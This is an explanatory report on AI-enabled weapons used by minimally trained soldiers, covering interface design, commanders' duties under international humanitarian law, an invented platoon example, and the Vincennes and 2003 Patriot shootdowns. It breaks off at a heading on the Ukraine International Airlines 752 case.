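# AI-enabled weapons for non-specialist operators: interface design and the legal position of commanders

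## What are AI-enabled weapons, and why are non-specialists operating them?

AI-enabled weapons use artificial intelligence to find, select or attack targets. They range from small explosive drones that steer themselves over the last part of their flight to munitions that search an area and strike whatever matches a stored target description. Armed forces increasingly issue them to soldiers with no technical background and a few hours or days of instruction.

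The legal duties stay with those soldiers and with the officers who approve their attacks. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, binds states, warring parties and individuals, not machines. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. People can follow these rules only if they have some idea of what the weapon will do after launch, and many users learn this from a short course and what the screen shows them.

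### Autonomous weapons, partial autonomy and decision aids

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which a UN group of government experts has provisionally agreed. The draft covers any weapon system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" during those tasks, even if a person has set the target parameters in advance. So a soldier who sends a munition to attack tanks in a certain valley is using an autonomous weapon if the munition picks the tank. The Israeli-made Harpy has worked this way since the 1990s. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its seeker detects a radar transmission, then dives on the transmitter without anyone approving that particular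 target.

Much of what soldiers call autonomous falls short of this. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. In March 2025 she found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine, where people used "autonomous" loosely for almost anything unmanned. Ukrainian units did have drones with some autonomous functions, such as terminal guidance, in which software flies the final approach after the pilot has chosen a target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module costs about $50 to $100, demonstrated this to CSIS. The pilot spots a moving truck in the video feed and flips one switch. A red square closes around the truck and the onboard computer takes over the flying.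 One algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network (a program that has learned from examples) keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it moves.

The United States is now buying drones of this type. In Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026), the California company Neros says its Archer AI can "fly itself to an operator-selected target". The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros. Perennial Autonomy, the other leader in the competition, says its drones are capable of "autonomous engagement", a phrase that does not specify who picks the target.

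A software update could move a drone from one category to the other. The Fourth Law is also testing software that finds and tracks targets by itself, and it hopes that pilots will one day only launch the drone and mark a waypoint on a map. That software would make the same airframe an autonomous weapon. The operator might notice little beyond having less to do. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that end users cannot always see where automation ends and autonomy begins.

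A decision aid recommends or ranks options, such as which targets to strike or whether to launch, but it leaves the decision to a person and does not carry out attacks itself. Israel's Gospel system, for example, recommends sites to intelligence analysts as possible targets. Puscas similarly says that software that detects a target, classifies it and presents it to a person who decides whether to engage is not an autonomous weapon as such, although some of its functions are autonomous. Bondar's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes numerous Ukrainian platforms that analyse battlefield and intelligence data for commanders. Such platforms are decision aids only if they propose or rank options, rather than just map or summarise the battlefield.

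Some systems combine these features. The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which four ground vehicles drove and detected simulated threats on their own. They fired only when a human operator ordered them to.

### Operator, commander and engineer

The operator sets up, launches, supervises or stops the weapon, and normally knows the controls, the drills and whatever the camera shows. The commander has the authority to order or approve the attack and may never touch the weapon. A commander knows the mission, the intelligence on the enemy and the reports of where friendly troops and civilians are, but usually hears about the state of the weapon second-hand. The engineer who built or tested the software knows what images it was trained on, how often it made mistakes in tests, and what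 terrain, weather and jamming those tests covered, but is usually far away and knows nothing about the attack being carried out.

This division of knowledge matters in target recognition. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software recognises targets at about 1 km on average in combat and at up to 2 km in the best conditions, and developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. An engineer can say which conditions allow recognition at 2 km and how old the latest training data are, while an operator may know only whether the software has drawn a box around a vehicle.

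For the most complex missions, planners fill part of the gap with detailed written plans. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by analysts he does not know, with satellite imagery, radar data and a minute-by-minute schedule. A squad that launches a small drone at a vehicle it has just spotted has no time for such a plan.

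A non-specialist is an operator or commander who has learned to use the weapon but not how engineers built and tested its AI. A pilot with hundreds of flying hours can be a non-specialist, and so can a colonel. Bondar warns that modern AI models are black boxes with unpredictable results in combat, so even the designers could not answer some questions.

### The human-machine interface

Much of what the operator learns during a mission comes through the human-machine interface, the displays, controls and messages through which a person monitors and directs a system. The formal definition, which Puscas takes from the international standard ISO 9241-110, covers every component of an interactive system that offers "information and controls for the user to accomplish specific tasks". In Puscas's example, the operator's input is the coordinates of a target, and the weapon system's output is its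 own coordinates and an assessment of collateral damage.

CSIS describes the controls and display of the VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems on Ukrainian drones. The pilot enters a PIN code before each mission, steers the drone, and commands it to lock on. The display shows live video with an enlarged inset for identifying targets, along with the radio link's signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio. When jamming pushes the signal-to-noise ratio close to zero or below, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has flown through the jammed zone. After lock-on the drone dives by itself, though the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

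If the link fails, the pilot can no longer send instructions to the drone or receive information from it, so the pilot has to have already entered anything the drone should take into account. The two readings concern only the radio, so the pilot has to judge from the video whether the software has locked on to the right vehicle.

Puscas writes that interfaces traditionally displayed what a system's engineers considered essential, and that human-centred design emerged in the 1980s to correct this. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera" and had little interest in flying the aircraft, so designers looked for interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. Terminal guidance similarly reduces the manual control needed to fly an attack drone at the most difficult moment of the flight.

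### Why the operators are changing

One reason non-specialists operate these weapons is the number being bought. The Drone Dominance Program, a two-year, $1.1 billion US effort, aims to field more than 200,000 AI-enabled attack drones by 2027 and to lower the target price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon). At that price a drone is closer to ammunition than to an aircraft, and it goes to ordinary infantry. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reported in September 2026 that the US Army had fielded 10,000 and was adding 30,000, enough for every squad. The Army could already operate them at platoon level but still had to qualify pilots in the squads, so the drones were arriving before the trained operators. Ukraine uses drones on a larger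 scale, but AI guidance was still rare there in 2024, when the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.

Flying these drones by hand is difficult. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video, controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle manually, and may see the picture two or three seconds late. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones generally succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. Bondar puts the success rate with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80 percent.

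Those figures are estimates on which several interviewees agreed, not trial results. Bondar's summary, that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, fits only the upper end of her general baseline of 10 to 20 percent. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The guidance therefore helps weak pilots most, which is why it opens the weapon to more people. Success here means a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point, whether or not the target was lawful.

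Training has become shorter as the skill required has fallen. CSIS reports that soldiers now learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to one day, whereas pilots once needed "extensive flight hours". It gives no figure for the older training, so the time saved is hard to calculate. In the first Drone Dominance trial, at Fort Benning in February and March 2026, operators had two hours of training on each system before the tests, according to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones*. That article reports that about 100 service members took part, while Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* gives a figure of roughly 60 operators.

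The two-hour figure is weak evidence about beginners. The participants came from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations units, and some may have flown drones for years. The two hours were also a condition of the trial, not the course that units receive. *Pa. Guard begins 'Drone Dominance' training program* (Rhen, 2026) reported a separate programme for the winning drones that June. At another Army contest, units competed effectively after about two hours with a drone they had never flown. An Army leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *Soldiers compete for best drone warfighter title* attributed such quick learning to good training in the fundamentals, and said that the Army is moving towards dedicated drone assignments. MOAA's *The Dawn of the Drone Wars* reports that the basic Army and Marine courses last at least a week, although officials say that a few hours are enough for a basic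 understanding. Drone pilots may well become more specialised in flying, then, while remaining non-specialists in the AI.

One person may also soon direct many vehicles at once. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", which DIU (2026) describes as software that translates a commander's intent, which may come by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of machines. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) explains that the goal is for a single service member without special training to command a whole group. One sample order has the vehicles hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow that order, the software has to work out what counts as a threat,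 and the person who gave the order may not know how it does so. The contest rules require a realistic picture of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control".

In a limited test on 8 January, one operator designated the targets, and a lead drone with three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds, according to Auterion, the contractor that supplied the software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the department will publish results for the orchestrator only when the competition ends, so control of mixed fleets by an untrained soldier remains a goal.

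### An invented example: the platoon

In this invented case, an infantry platoon has loitering munitions, explosive drones that circle over an area until they find a target. Each munition searches a 2 km by 3 km box for 30 minutes and attacks armoured vehicles that its software recognises. The operator has had two days' training, and a company commander approves the launch. Neither knows how engineers built or tested the recognition software.

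Under the UN draft this is an autonomous weapon, even though people chose the area, the time limit and the type of target. The commander is approving a search of six square kilometres over half an hour, and perhaps nobody has yet seen the vehicle that the munition will hit. A truck at 40 km/h crosses the long side of that area in four and a half minutes, so the traffic at the end of the search may be entirely different from the traffic at launch. Suppose also that the manufacturer tested the software on tanks in open summer fields, and the platoon launches over a snow-covered village with tractors in its yards. The operator and the commander would have reason to worry about the difference only if they had learned of it from the course, the instructions or the screen.

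## What does the law require a commander to know before and during an attack?

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, and Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Neither article mentions software or error rates, but a commander has to find out certain facts to carry out the duties they impose.

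The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined, also requires them to take precautions. Its exact scope is disputed, as a speaker giving a personal view noted at a Sanremo roundtable recorded by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pairs the duties in Article 57 with customary rules, so on the ICRC's account an American commander needs much the same facts as a British one.

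### The duties, one at a time

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the people planning or ordering an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as an ambulance. A soldier aiming at a tank needs to know that it is an enemy tank, but a commander launching an autonomous weapon needs to know what the software will accept as a target and how often it accepts the wrong thing. The intelligence staff can say which vehicles are in the area, but only the test record shows how often the software confuses them. The weapon itself can report little more than that an image matches its stored description.

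Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes verification as a duty of effort, not of result. An army must use the most effective means reasonably available, look for more information when in doubt, and never attack on mere suspicion, but it need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. He gives the example of Iraq in 2003, where US forces located enemy leaders by intercepting satellite phones. The intercept gave the position of a phone, which its owner might have passed to someone else. A stored target description has a similar weakness, because an armoured ambulance can have the same hull and tracks as a troop carrier.

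For *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI consulted states and experts. They thought that technical indicators were better suited to identifying objects that are military by nature, such as a base, than objects that are military only because of their present use, such as a school that has become a headquarters. A tank is military by nature, while a tractor hauling ammunition is military only because of its use. Software that recognises only shapes is unlikely to distinguish that tractor from one hauling hay.

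Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Quéguiner gives examples from two air campaigns. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In 1991, pilots over Iraq were advised to attack city bridges along their length, in the hope that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. For a loitering munition, the equivalent choices are the position and size of the search box, the length of the search, the hour of the day and the type of target. The commander therefore needs to know before launch which of these the crew can change, and whether another available weapon would achieve the same result at less risk to civilians. Quéguiner thinks a state must use its most precise weapons where that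 is practicable, although it has no duty to buy them. He concedes that most legal writers disagree.

Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners to apply the proportionality rule before launch, weighing the expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They need an estimate of who will be near the point of impact, which the intelligence staff can provide, what the warhead does at that distance, which can be taken from the test record, and what destroying the target is worth, which the commander has to judge. Quéguiner writes that the US procedure for estimating civilian harm in Iraq reportedly worked rather well for targets planned in advance but badly for those that appeared suddenly, because there was no time for a precise assessment. An autonomous weapon is also used against targets that appear suddenly, and the commander has to make the assessment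 before they appear.

The commander also needs to know how many strikes are possible. Britain, Australia and several other states have declared that "military advantage" means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole. If a platoon sends four munitions as a single attack, a commander who counts their combined advantage should also count their combined expected harm.

Article 51(4) prohibits three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be so directed, and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Before launch, the commander therefore needs evidence from tests that the weapon, with the chosen settings and in that terrain, attacks what it is meant to attack and stays within the area set for it.

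Article 51(5) gives two further examples of indiscriminate attacks. They are attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, as in Article 57, and bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one. To avoid the second, the commander needs intelligence on roughly where the expected targets are and what lies between them. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether this rule forbids sending an autonomous weapon to attack several distinct targets without fresh authorisation, or allows it as long as the targets form part of a larger, coherent objective.

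After launch, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. They therefore need to know what has changed since launch, whether the weapon can still be stopped, and for how long. They have to get this information from observers and the weapon's display. On 14 April 1999, according to Quéguiner, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy their aircraft were attacking in Yugoslavia was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles, and called off the attack. In another case from that war, a pilot who had released a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

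States disagree about whether this duty requires someone to supervise an autonomous weapon throughout its flight. Some say it does, and also cite Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that the stricter reading could outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall. The words "if it becomes apparent" favour the second group, since they contain no explicit requirement to keep watching. But the duty to choose means carefully still applies before launch, and if civilians may enter the area, that duty is a reason to prefer a weapon the operator can stop.

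### What counts as feasible, and as available

Several states have declared how they interpret these duties, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database reproduces their declarations. Britain understands "feasible" as "that which is practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Spain defines it in nearly the same way.

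The declarations differ more on what information a commander may rely on. Austria treats the information "actually available" at the time of the decision as decisive. Britain and New Zealand refer to information "reasonably available". Belgium refers to relevant information that was available at the time and that the commander could feasibly have obtained.

Suppose the manufacturer has a test report showing poor results in snow, but nobody has sent it to the unit. Under the Austrian wording, the commander did not have that information. Under the Belgian wording, it also matters whether the commander could have asked for it in time. A platoon commander under fire could not, but the commander of a brigade that received the weapon three months earlier probably could. All of the declarations rule out hindsight, so the needed facts are facts to ask for before the attack. A later section covers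 whether launching without the answers is unlawful.

### Who plans or decides?

Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", without naming a rank. Switzerland once declared that Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. On that reading, the company commander in the platoon example would have had no duty under the paragraph, because a company is one level below a battalion. Switzerland withdrew the reservation in June 2005, and WIPO's list now shows only Switzerland's acceptance of an international fact-finding commission.

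The Swiss position was always unusual. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where even junior officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The commentary concludes that the high command must instruct its personnel well enough for low ranks to act correctly. The British declaration also refers to commanders and "others responsible for planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks".

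There are two views on who is responsible for deciding to use an autonomous weapon. The first places responsibility on a single person, normally the commander who authorises the weapon's activation. The second spreads it over everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the targeting. Critics of the second view fear that it will leave nobody fully responsible. Its defenders answer that armies already make decisions this way, and that it works as long as everyone knows who decides what. Boulanin and colleagues cite the same German paper for both, which suggests that the two views are closer than they seem.

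Article 57(2)(a) makes no exception for short training, so it may cover an operator with two days' training, depending on what that operator is left to decide. If the company commander has fixed the box, the time limit and the target type, the operator is carrying out the commander's decision. If the order is only to stop armour coming down the valley, and the operator draws the box and sets the timer, the operator is choosing the method of attack.

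The duty to cancel an attack applies to the operator in either case. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel, but according to the Red Cross commentary it applies above all to those who carry out the attack. Some lawyers have argued that in a large coordinated operation only the people giving the orders can judge proportionality, since one tank driver cannot know what destroying one bridge contributes to the plan. Quéguiner acknowledges this difficulty but argues that a driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least hold fire until they have left, or ask for confirmation of the order. The same applies to an operator who sees a school bus beside the vehicle that the munition has selected, provided that the interface shows the target area and has a control for stopping the attack.

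Commanders may rely on facts that others have gathered. Quéguiner notes that most planners never see the target and work from intelligence reports. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information, and the planners are responsible if they misjudge reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Software that recommends targets adds another step to this process. As with any other report, a commander who receives a recommendation needs to know what data it is based on and how old that data is.

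### A judgement that has to last

With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come well before the strike. A core problem, according to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target or the time and place of the strike.

Quéguiner writes that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker has to update the information and check that the target is still a military objective. In an ordinary air strike, staff may choose the target in the morning and the pilot can check it again in the afternoon. With a munition that searches by itself, the delay may come after the last human check. The commander can no longer verify a particular vehicle and has to judge instead that anything the software selects in the search area before the search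 ends will be a lawful target.

For the platoon, that judgement must hold for half an hour. A truck at 40 km/h covers 20 km in that time, so the intelligence staff would have to consider traffic far outside the box. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.5 km, and could start well outside the box and be beside the target when the munition dives. Cutting the search to five minutes would reduce these distances to about 3.3 km and 400 metres. The platoon could then look again before each new launch, but it would use more munitions and might miss a tank that arrives late.

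Lawyers have not settled when such an attack begins. It might begin at activation, by analogy with the treaty rules on landmines, which treat placing a mine as using it, or later, when the munition reaches its area or selects a particular vehicle. The United States argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. If the attack begins at activation, the commander must finish verifying the target by then, and afterwards has only the duty to cancel or suspend the attack. If it begins when the software selects a vehicle, the duty to verify applies at that moment, when there may be no human watching. Giving the munition new instructions in flight, such as a different target type, may start a new attack that needs a new assessment.

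Most states avoid specifying how many minutes may pass between a commander's assessment and the attack. In 2020 the chair of the UN expert group summarised their view as requiring human judgement to be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. Boulanin and colleagues describe a prevailing approach in which the gap must be shorter when the surroundings are less predictable and civilians are more likely to be there. It might be hours over an empty stretch of sea, but only minutes in a village with a road through it, where an unsupervised search might not be allowed at all.

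Some states believe that software could eventually make parts of these assessments, while others insist that only people can make them. Both expect the user to foresee whether the weapon's effects would be unlawful, so the user needs to know the same facts under either view.

### The list, and the platoon's answers

The following table is an inference from the duties above, and no treaty contains it. The last column adds two details to the invented example: the munition has an abort command that works over the radio, and the two-day course did not cover what happens when the radio fails.

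| What the commander needs to know | Duty | When | Who or what can supply it | The platoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type: what the software will accept | 57(2)(a)(i), 51(4) | Before launch | Weapon settings and instructions | Armoured vehicles; nobody knows whether that includes armoured ambulances |
| Error rates in these conditions | 57(2)(a)(i), 51(4) | Before launch | Test record, together with intelligence on what else is in the area | Unknown; the tests used tanks in summer fields, and this is a snowy village with tractors |
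| Search area and duration | 57(2)(a)(ii), 51(4) | Before launch | Weapon settings; test record on whether it stays in the box | 6 square km for 30 minutes |
| Number of attacks possible | 57(2)(a)(iii), 51(5) | Before launch | Weapon instructions and the launch order | One for each munition launched |
| Expected civilian presence | 57(2)(a)(iii), 57(2)(b), 51(5) | Before launch and until the strike | Intelligence staff and observers | An inhabited village; numbers and movements unknown |
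| Means of stopping the weapon | 57(2)(a)(ii), 57(2)(b) | Before launch and until the strike | Instructions; display for whether it still works | Abort command, by radio only |
| What happens if the link is lost | 57(2)(a)(ii), 57(2)(b) | Before launch | Instructions and test record | Unknown; the munition may keep searching or shut itself down |

The company commander can read the area, the duration and the number of attacks from the settings and the launch order. The commander could learn more about civilians by calling the intelligence staff or flying a camera drone over the village. The platoon depends on engineers to explain the error rate and what the weapon does if it loses its link, and it needs their answers before it goes into action.

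The share of wrong attacks also depends on what is in the box, so even a good test report would not settle the error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software recognises 90 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 5 percent of tractors for them. In a box with two armoured vehicles and 20 tractors, it would mark an average of 1.8 armoured vehicles and one tractor, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. With only two tractors in the box, about one match in twenty would be wrong. Somebody has to combine the two percentages, which the engineer knows, with the number of tractors, which the intelligence staff may know. If snow has changed the percentages, the result will be unreliable even if the count is accurate. Without any figures, the commander can still move the box to a stretch of road outside the village, where there are fewer tractors to mistake for armoured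 vehicles.

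## What happened when crews misread automated weapons?

In 1988, 2003 and 2020, air-defence crews using automated systems misidentified and shot down two airliners and two friendly military aircraft. The errors had different origins. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser misread correct data. In 2003, the software in Patriot missile batteries misclassified aircraft. In 2020, by Iran's account, a crew near Tehran had moved its launcher without resetting the direction it was facing.

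### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport. The cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles formed a single combat system, Aegis, which was suspected first. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, navy leaders worried for weeks about the system's reputation, until leaked findings blamed its operators.

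Those findings came from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His report appears in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by two senior officers who reviewed it, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Aegis had recorded its own data, so analysts could reconstruct the flight second by second and identify many of the crew's button presses. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent radio queries and read the codes that aircraft transponders returned. The recordings show that the airliner returned one code throughout, 6760 in Mode III, a mode that civil and military aircraft both use. Sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also reported a climbing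 aircraft with a Mode III code. The analysts could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers had displayed on their own consoles.

The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them. The wrong identity came from a separate identification friend or foe (IFF) unit. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the zone from which the unit accepted replies stayed over the airfield, because the operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions could carry signals unusually far, and the unit probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The unit displayed a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, and although the code never reappeared, few people in the room questioned him.

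The mistaken reports of a dive came from a petty officer who was calling out the aircraft's range and altitude over an internal voice circuit. His reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles (28 km) away, when he began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he had confused altitude with range, which was falling, or had read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

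The claim that the display misled the crew is partly right. The captain relied mainly on four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Someone had to read the altitude from a small panel at a console, and the captain normally left this to operators with more training in it. The screens also showed labels that the crew typed in. One operator tagged the airliner "F-14", so the crew's own guess appeared beside the radar data. The air corridor was 20 miles wide but appeared as a single line. The airliner was three or four miles off the centre, well inside the corridor, but the captain treated this as suspicious.

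About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the missiles' impact. The captain decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. The first false report that the aircraft was diving came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The captain was also directing the gun battle. One gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, two operators thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight, and their captain judged it no threat, though his decision was easier because it was not heading for his ship.

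Some of the controls were also awkward. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer in charge of air defence completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" and getting a prompt to select a weapon. This slowed the launch, but none of the prompts gave anyone a reason to recheck the altitude.

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by any US sailor. He attributed the errors largely to stress, lack of time and the crew's fixation on the gun battle. He called Aegis's performance excellent and added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Both men were judging their own military's conduct, so their findings on blame were more open to bias than the recorded altitudes were.

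The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false dive mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and criticised the captain's air-warfare adviser for not checking the console in front of him. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning and could have attacked from its true height. He still wanted the large screens to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on those screens and making the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft. Aegis gave the crew the correct altitude, but the captain had to look away from the gun battle to find it, while he could hear the false one without effort.

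The first official account repeated the crew's mistake. The crew reported hitting an aircraft that was descending through 7,800 feet, and Crowe told the public that it was diving at more than 500 mph outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 mph.

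The Pentagon cleared the captain, Will Rogers, and his crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In a covering memorandum to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Secretary of Defense ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of one person, whose name is blacked out in the released copy.

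### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and the navigator.

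The battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. The crew read the symbol correctly, but the software had misclassified the aircraft. Its criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought that criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter.

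The battery's crew believed the symbol, and their only check seemed to confirm it when the aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit did not necessarily warn of such a failure. The aircrew had checked their IFF switches and had no reason to think that friendly forces could not identify them. The battery could also have queried the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

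The crew's display also lacked the wider air picture. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting had not been enough on the Vincennes, where the captain had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles and let the airliner come much closer, but nobody used the extra time to check its altitude.

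The board listed these contributory factors: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training, the battery's isolation, IFF on both sides, and the routing of aircraft. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but the board concluded that those rules were not robust enough. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. A report by the British defence minister Ivor Caplin, quoted in The Register (2004), was harsher, describing "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The board called the crew fully trained, but a fully trained crew can still be inexperienced, and the board's findings point to weaknesses in the training.

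On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The public findings on this case are less detailed than those on the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, says in its unclassified summary that the software classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not describe the crew's display or say how long they had to act, and it cautions that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

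It does identify three wider shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information to form a common picture. Patriot's procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, which made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to examine each target. But in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, in the same skies as some 41,000 coalition flights.

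With roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare mistakes were likely to kill someone. The tractors in the platoon's search box pose the same problem. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about one in six of these targets was friendly. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, but it still wanted operators to have more control. It said this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

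John Hawley, a psychologist who studied both shootdowns for the US Army, put more weight on what the Army already knew. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn when to doubt its classifications. Engineers had automated most of the engagement without thinking enough about what the people supervising it would need in order to step in. His account is consistent with the British finding on false alarms, and it traces the training fault to decisions made years before the war.

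### Ukraine International Airlines 752

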